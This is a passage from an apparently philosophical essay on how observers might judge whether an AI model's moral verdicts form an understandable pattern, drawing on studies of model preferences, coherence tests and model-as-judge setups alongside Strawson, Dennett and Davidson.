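A model's values also depend on the task it is performing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between 50 outcomes under five conditions: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between conditions. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across conditions was 2.47 times the smallest. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. In news articles, Reddit posts and answers to the bare question, it did so for none.

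Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected. A person who writes a school essay also adapts to the reader, but we can usually ask her later what she really thinks. Asking a model the bare question doesn't provide the same check, because it produced results as distinctive as the other conditions did.

It is also unclear how much these preferences guide a model's behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted preference scores to seven models, and the scores predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then set writing tasks and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the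 models to try hard produced better work 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Perhaps the scores predict what a model will pick but not how hard it will work, which matters more for reactivity than for receptivity.

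Together these results suggest that an observer can learn the broad order of a model's values, such as that it ranks nuclear war as worse than a debt. The finer weights, which make Model E strange, are much less certain.

### Ordinary people

The philosopher David Shoemaker traces the present debate about responsibility to P. F. Strawson's 1962 article *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson thought that holding people responsible means being ready to feel resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes towards them. We have these attitudes towards people we can reason with and make demands of. We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone who is severely deranged, and think about how to treat or manage them. On this view, responsibility is a relation between members of a moral community, so it is natural to require that an agent's reasons make sense to the people who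 would hold it to account.

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit strengthen the case in *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015), where they argue that people need others to help maintain their capacity to respond to reasons. We notice reasons partly because we know that others expect us to and may blame us if we don't. A friend who says "You promised" points out a failure and also helps sustain the capacity to avoid the next one. If this is right, an agent whose reasons nobody could follow would miss the criticism that maintains human receptivity to reasons.

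Ordinary people could learn to predict Model E, much as they learn to predict the tides. But if they told it that the lunch break was a kindness, it would reply that the neighbour had now suffered twice, and they would not know how to answer. They would probably stop arguing with it and plan their building work around it, which is to take the objective attitude towards it.

#### Which people

Ordinary people don't all weigh reasons in the same way. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions, from people in 233 countries and territories, about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in a group that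 included much of Latin America, and people in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing more people. The respondents were volunteers, most of them young men who had been to college, so they don't represent even the populations of their own countries.

Suppose a model gives the young only a slight advantage. Its pattern would look more natural to people in Tokyo than to people in Bogotá, but it seems odd that whether the model is responsible should depend on the city where it is judged.

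A defender of the common standard can reply that people in these countries differ mainly in how much weight they give to considerations they all recognise. Someone in Bogotá can understand why a person in Tokyo gives weight to the claims of old people. The condition requires only that the observer understand the pattern, which is less demanding than sharing the weights behind it.

Some evidence also suggests that people resemble each other more than models resemble them. *Randomness, Not Representation* compared survey answers from 15 countries with the answers of models told to respond as people from those countries. The average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.1 times the distance between people of different countries. Software-optimised prompts reduced this to 1.9 times. The questions covered general social attitudes, and models have improved since, but these figures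 suggest that "human" can be a useful category even though humans disagree.

If people are to judge whether a pattern is understandable, someone has to choose which people. Mazeika and colleagues propose a citizen assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public, which discusses a question before deciding it. In their experiment, they used a simulated assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, as a target for changing a model's values. We could learn from it what Americans find understandable only as far as a model can imitate them.

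A more serious objection is that a whole community can share a blind spot. Robert's neighbours in the American South before the Civil War would find it understandable to give an enslaved person's pain no weight. A conversation with outsiders might correct them, as McGeer and Pettit's view gives reason to hope, but by that standard a model that reasoned like them would pass until the conversation took place.

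### Experts and ideal reasoners

Someone better at moral reasoning might escape the prejudices of their time. In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction between potential victims based on age or other personal features, while the Moral Machine's volunteers strongly preferred to spare the young.

Experts may also see order that others miss. Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance and recall it accurately, while novices find it as hard to remember as a random arrangement. An expert in ethics might likewise see a principle in verdicts that look arbitrary to most of us.

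It is hard to say who the moral experts are. In the experiments on cluttered stories, professional philosophers did no better than anyone else at picking out what mattered, and philosophers have long disagreed about the major questions. We could imagine an ideal observer instead, but it isn't clear what we should idealise. If the ideal observer approves only morally correct patterns, the condition becomes even more demanding than Wolf's view. If she understands minds perfectly, she will understand even Warren's fear of the aerial, and nobody will fail the condition.

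McKenna's description suggests a more modest idealisation, in which the interviewer is sane and reasonable but needn't be right about everything. We can imagine an interviewer without the faults that would spoil an ordinary interview, such as haste, prejudice and ignorance of the facts, but with otherwise ordinary human judgement.

This interviewer could do more with Model E than an ordinary person could. She would recognize part of its scale from Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman's finding in the 1990s that patients' memories of a painful medical procedure depended mostly on its worst and final moments and hardly at all on its length. She could also say exactly what is wrong with the rest. The neighbour feels better during the lunch break, and at every other moment she feels the same as she would have without it. Something that is better for her at one time and worse at none can't be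 worse for her overall. Model E violates this principle whenever relief interrupts pain.

She might still hesitate over whether Model E fails the condition. It has made a mistake about how to add up pain, as philosophers have too, which is different from failing to recognise pain as a reason at all. She could try the interviewer's argument on the model, because if it recognises the neighbour's pain as a reason and can follow the argument, it might abandon its scale.

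### A formal standard

All of these standards depend on somebody's judgement, but Dennett's account of patterns suggests one that doesn't. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on along each row. Sending the picture as a list of dots takes 900 bits, one for each dot, and sending the rule takes far fewer. If random noise has changed some dots, we can send the rule and a list of exceptions, which still saves space until the exceptions take up as much room as the dots. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

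We can apply the same idea to verdicts. Suppose a model has judged 960 scenarios "wrong" or "not wrong", so that the full list takes 960 bits. If a rule matches all but 40 of the verdicts, it takes about 240 bits to specify the number of exceptions and which scenarios they are. If the rule takes 300 bits, the whole description takes 540 instead of 960, so the verdicts have a pattern. If the model tossed a coin each time, any rule would leave so many exceptions that listing them would save nothing.

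This measure handles the invented values that raised the problem. Each exception we add about Alice, Bob or Carol lengthens the description, and a theory that needs one exception for every verdict is no shorter than a list of the verdicts. Millhouse (2021) proposes a related criterion, on which a system has a pattern only if a short program can compute the interpretation that finds it there. That would exclude an interpreter who can make sense of a model's verdicts only by using a very long and complicated dictionary.

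Judging a pattern by whether its rule is shorter than the list of verdicts still depends partly on us, because the length of a rule depends on the language we write it in. "Count how often the pain starts" is short in English because English has words for pain and starting. In a language without them, the rule would need a long preamble to define them. The preamble has a fixed length, so it becomes negligible once the list is long enough, but with a few hundred verdicts, the choice of language can decide whether the rule is shorter than the list.

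A formal measure can detect that verdicts follow a rule, but not whether the rule has anything to do with moral reasons. Model E passes because one sentence predicts all its verdicts. Model C, which condemns everything, passes for the same reason, and the rule about odd-numbered steps also allows a shorter description of Model B's record. The shoplifter who thinks only about cameras and guards passes too.

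#### Ladders of better and worse

The obvious fix is to decide beforehand what the verdicts should depend on. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this with a subset of Mazeika and colleagues' statements. They cite the philosophical point that a utility function is easy to fit to past choices, and ask whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For each statement, they had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions, making a ladder of seven rungs from least to most worth choosing. They kept 100 ladders. Models then chose between every rung and each of 30 other statements, twenty times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, its chance of choosing the ladder's statement should never fall from a lower rung to a higher one.

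On average across 16 models and settings, only 59.5% of these series never fell. But when Ajayi and colleagues showed the models two rungs of the same ladder side by side, the models picked the higher one 97% of the time. The models could tell which of two outcomes was better, but often didn't apply that ranking when they compared each outcome with something else.

| Model | Series that never fall | Series with a statistically clear trend |
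|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid, no reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% |

The middle column is hard to interpret by itself. A model that picks every rung over the comparison statement gets full marks because its series never falls, just as Model C had no order violations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in that column and lowest in the last, and its average curve was notably flat. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, shows the reverse. Its choices usually rose with the ladder but dipped somewhere along the way, and even a tiny dip counts as a failure. GLM-4.5-Hybrid is the better example of coherence because it did well in both columns.

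Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-Mini was more coherent than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning, which conflicts with the claim that coherence grows with scale. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most, and best on matters of life and death.

This still depends partly on a human observer, because somebody had to decide that the seventh rung was better than the sixth. Once we let people say which changes make things worse, they can also say that an uninterrupted headache is worse than one with a break in it, and then Model E fails.

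### Other models as judges

In that experiment, another model, GPT-5.5, made most of the final decisions about which ladders to keep, so in effect it decided which patterns a sensible agent ought to follow. People first reviewed the drafts and marked 35 for revision, and then GPT-5.5 judged all 146. A ladder went into the main experiment only if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher rung in at least 95% of pairs, raised no strong objection to the steps between rungs, and put the seven rungs in exactly the intended order.

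A judge of this kind can read hundreds of thousands of verdicts, so it could find regularities that no human interviewer would have time to notice. If it can explain them in a sentence, people can check the explanation for themselves. It would find Model E's scale quickly, and without it we might take a long time to see that the lunch breaks were what mattered.

But a model's agreement may not be independent evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable, and suspect this is because developers train them on overlapping text. If the judge and the model under test learned the same odd habit, the judge would not flag it. If the judge learned its standards from human writing, its approval is only indirect evidence of what ordinary people would approve, and it might be better to ask them directly.

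A judge may also be bad at representing what someone else values, which Fischer and Ravizza's observer has to understand. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce a model's answers, and the departures were large. An observer whose judgements of a person's preferences contradict each other is poorly placed to say whether that person's choices make sense.

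We can reduce these problems by testing the judge as we would test an instrument. Zhou and Ackerman's judges worked in panels of three, saw each pair of texts in both orders and didn't know what the researchers expected. They reliably detected the effect of urging a model to try hard, so their failure to detect any effect of the sponsor's offer is informative. For moral verdicts, we could check whether the judge's explanation helps people predict the next hundred cases. Such checks make models useful assistants to some other observer, but they don't tell us whose judgement should prevail when the judge and the people disagree.

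### How alien a pattern can be

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought there was a limit to how strange a mind could be. If you know no German and hear a man say "Es regnet" whenever it rains, you guess that he means it is raining, but only because you assume that he notices rain and says what he believes. If he might believe anything, the words could mean that the sun is shining, and he would be wrong every time. We can't observe his meanings or his beliefs directly, so we can work out one only by making assumptions about the other. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. This is known as the principle of charity.

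Invented values raise the same problem. A model's verdicts depend on both its values and how it reasons from them, so if we leave both open, we can fit any pattern of verdicts. If Davidson is right, an observer can learn the model's values only by relying on her own sense of what is worth valuing.

Dennett holds a similar view of the intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what is rational given them. In chess, he says, this usually rules out ninety per cent of an opponent's legal moves. He thinks that we couldn't have any dealings with each other without this ability to predict, and that when the predictions succeed, they do so because there is a real pattern in the behaviour.

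Both views allow for Model E. It agrees with us that headaches hurt, that hurting people counts against an act, and that it doesn't matter whose headache it is. We can identify its disagreement about lunch breaks only because we agree about so much else. On Davidson's view, we could never have grounds for saying that a model recognises moral reasons if it shared none of our moral judgements. If it applied "wrong" to none of the things we think wrong, it would be better to translate its word as meaning something else.

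A natural objection is that this confuses what exists with what we can recognise. The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could never understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Perhaps we are in the same position with some machine's ethics.

Dennett says that creatures with other senses or interests might readily see patterns that are invisible to us, and that those patterns would have been there all along. He also says that a pattern is by definition something that somebody could recognise, though it needn't be us. A very strange model could therefore have a real pattern in its verdicts that we can detect only by noticing that a computer can compress them. Compressibility wouldn't show that the pattern is a *moral* one, however, because verdicts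 that followed an elaborate rule about the spelling of the victims' names could also be compressed.

Nagel's nine-year-olds would also have evidence for relativity, since adults could use the theory to make predictions that the children could check. A machine with a better grasp of ethics than ours might similarly persuade us in enough cases we do understand to give us reason to trust it in one we don't. Model E can't earn our trust this way about lunch breaks, because it always explains itself by citing a neighbour who was glad of the rest.

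### Models that fail only one standard

Suppose a model's measured preferences and stated principles all concern consequences, but it judges promises as an ordinary decent person would. It says that breaking a promise is wrong even when nobody would be worse off. Ordinary people, experts and other models find these verdicts sensible, and a short rule predicts them. Only an observer who judges them by the model's own values finds them puzzling. She can conclude either that the verdicts don't come from the model's values or that she has measured those values badly. Switching from school essays to news articles can change such measurements, so it would be rash to accept the first explanation before considering the second.

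Suppose a model gives people who will live ten thousand years from now exactly as much weight as the living, and so objects to many small conveniences that leave waste behind. The principle is short, consistent with the model's other values and familiar to moral philosophers, and other models can apply it. Most people would find the model exasperating. They could follow its reasoning and argue with it, which is most of what Strawson's moral community requires, but few of them could live by its demands. Whether the model fails by their standard depends on which of these we ask of them.

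Suppose a model trained in a thoroughly prejudiced society consistently gives one group's pain half the weight of everybody else's. The model could fail the test only if experts set the standard, because its values explain its verdicts, people in that society find them unremarkable, the rule is short, and models trained on the same society's books give the same verdicts. An expert who has escaped the prejudice will say that the model is missing a reason, but the model will pass if the only experts available share the prejudice.

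It is harder for a model to fail only the formal standard. Suppose a model judges case by case, as a wise friend might, so that everyone finds each verdict sensible but nobody can state the rule. With 200 verdicts, any accurate description of its judgement might well be longer than the list of verdicts. But if people can predict its verdicts, they use some procedure whose description has a fixed length, and a long enough list will exceed that length. The model would then meet the formal standard, so its earlier failure was due to the small number of verdicts tested.

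Finally, a panel of other models might judge the model's verdicts incoherent even though people can follow them, experts can defend them, the model's values explain them and a short rule predicts them. The panel might have found a problem that the other standards missed, so the tester should ask it for an example. If it can't give one that a person can check, the most likely explanation is that the models on the panel have learned a narrower range of human morality than the model they are judging.
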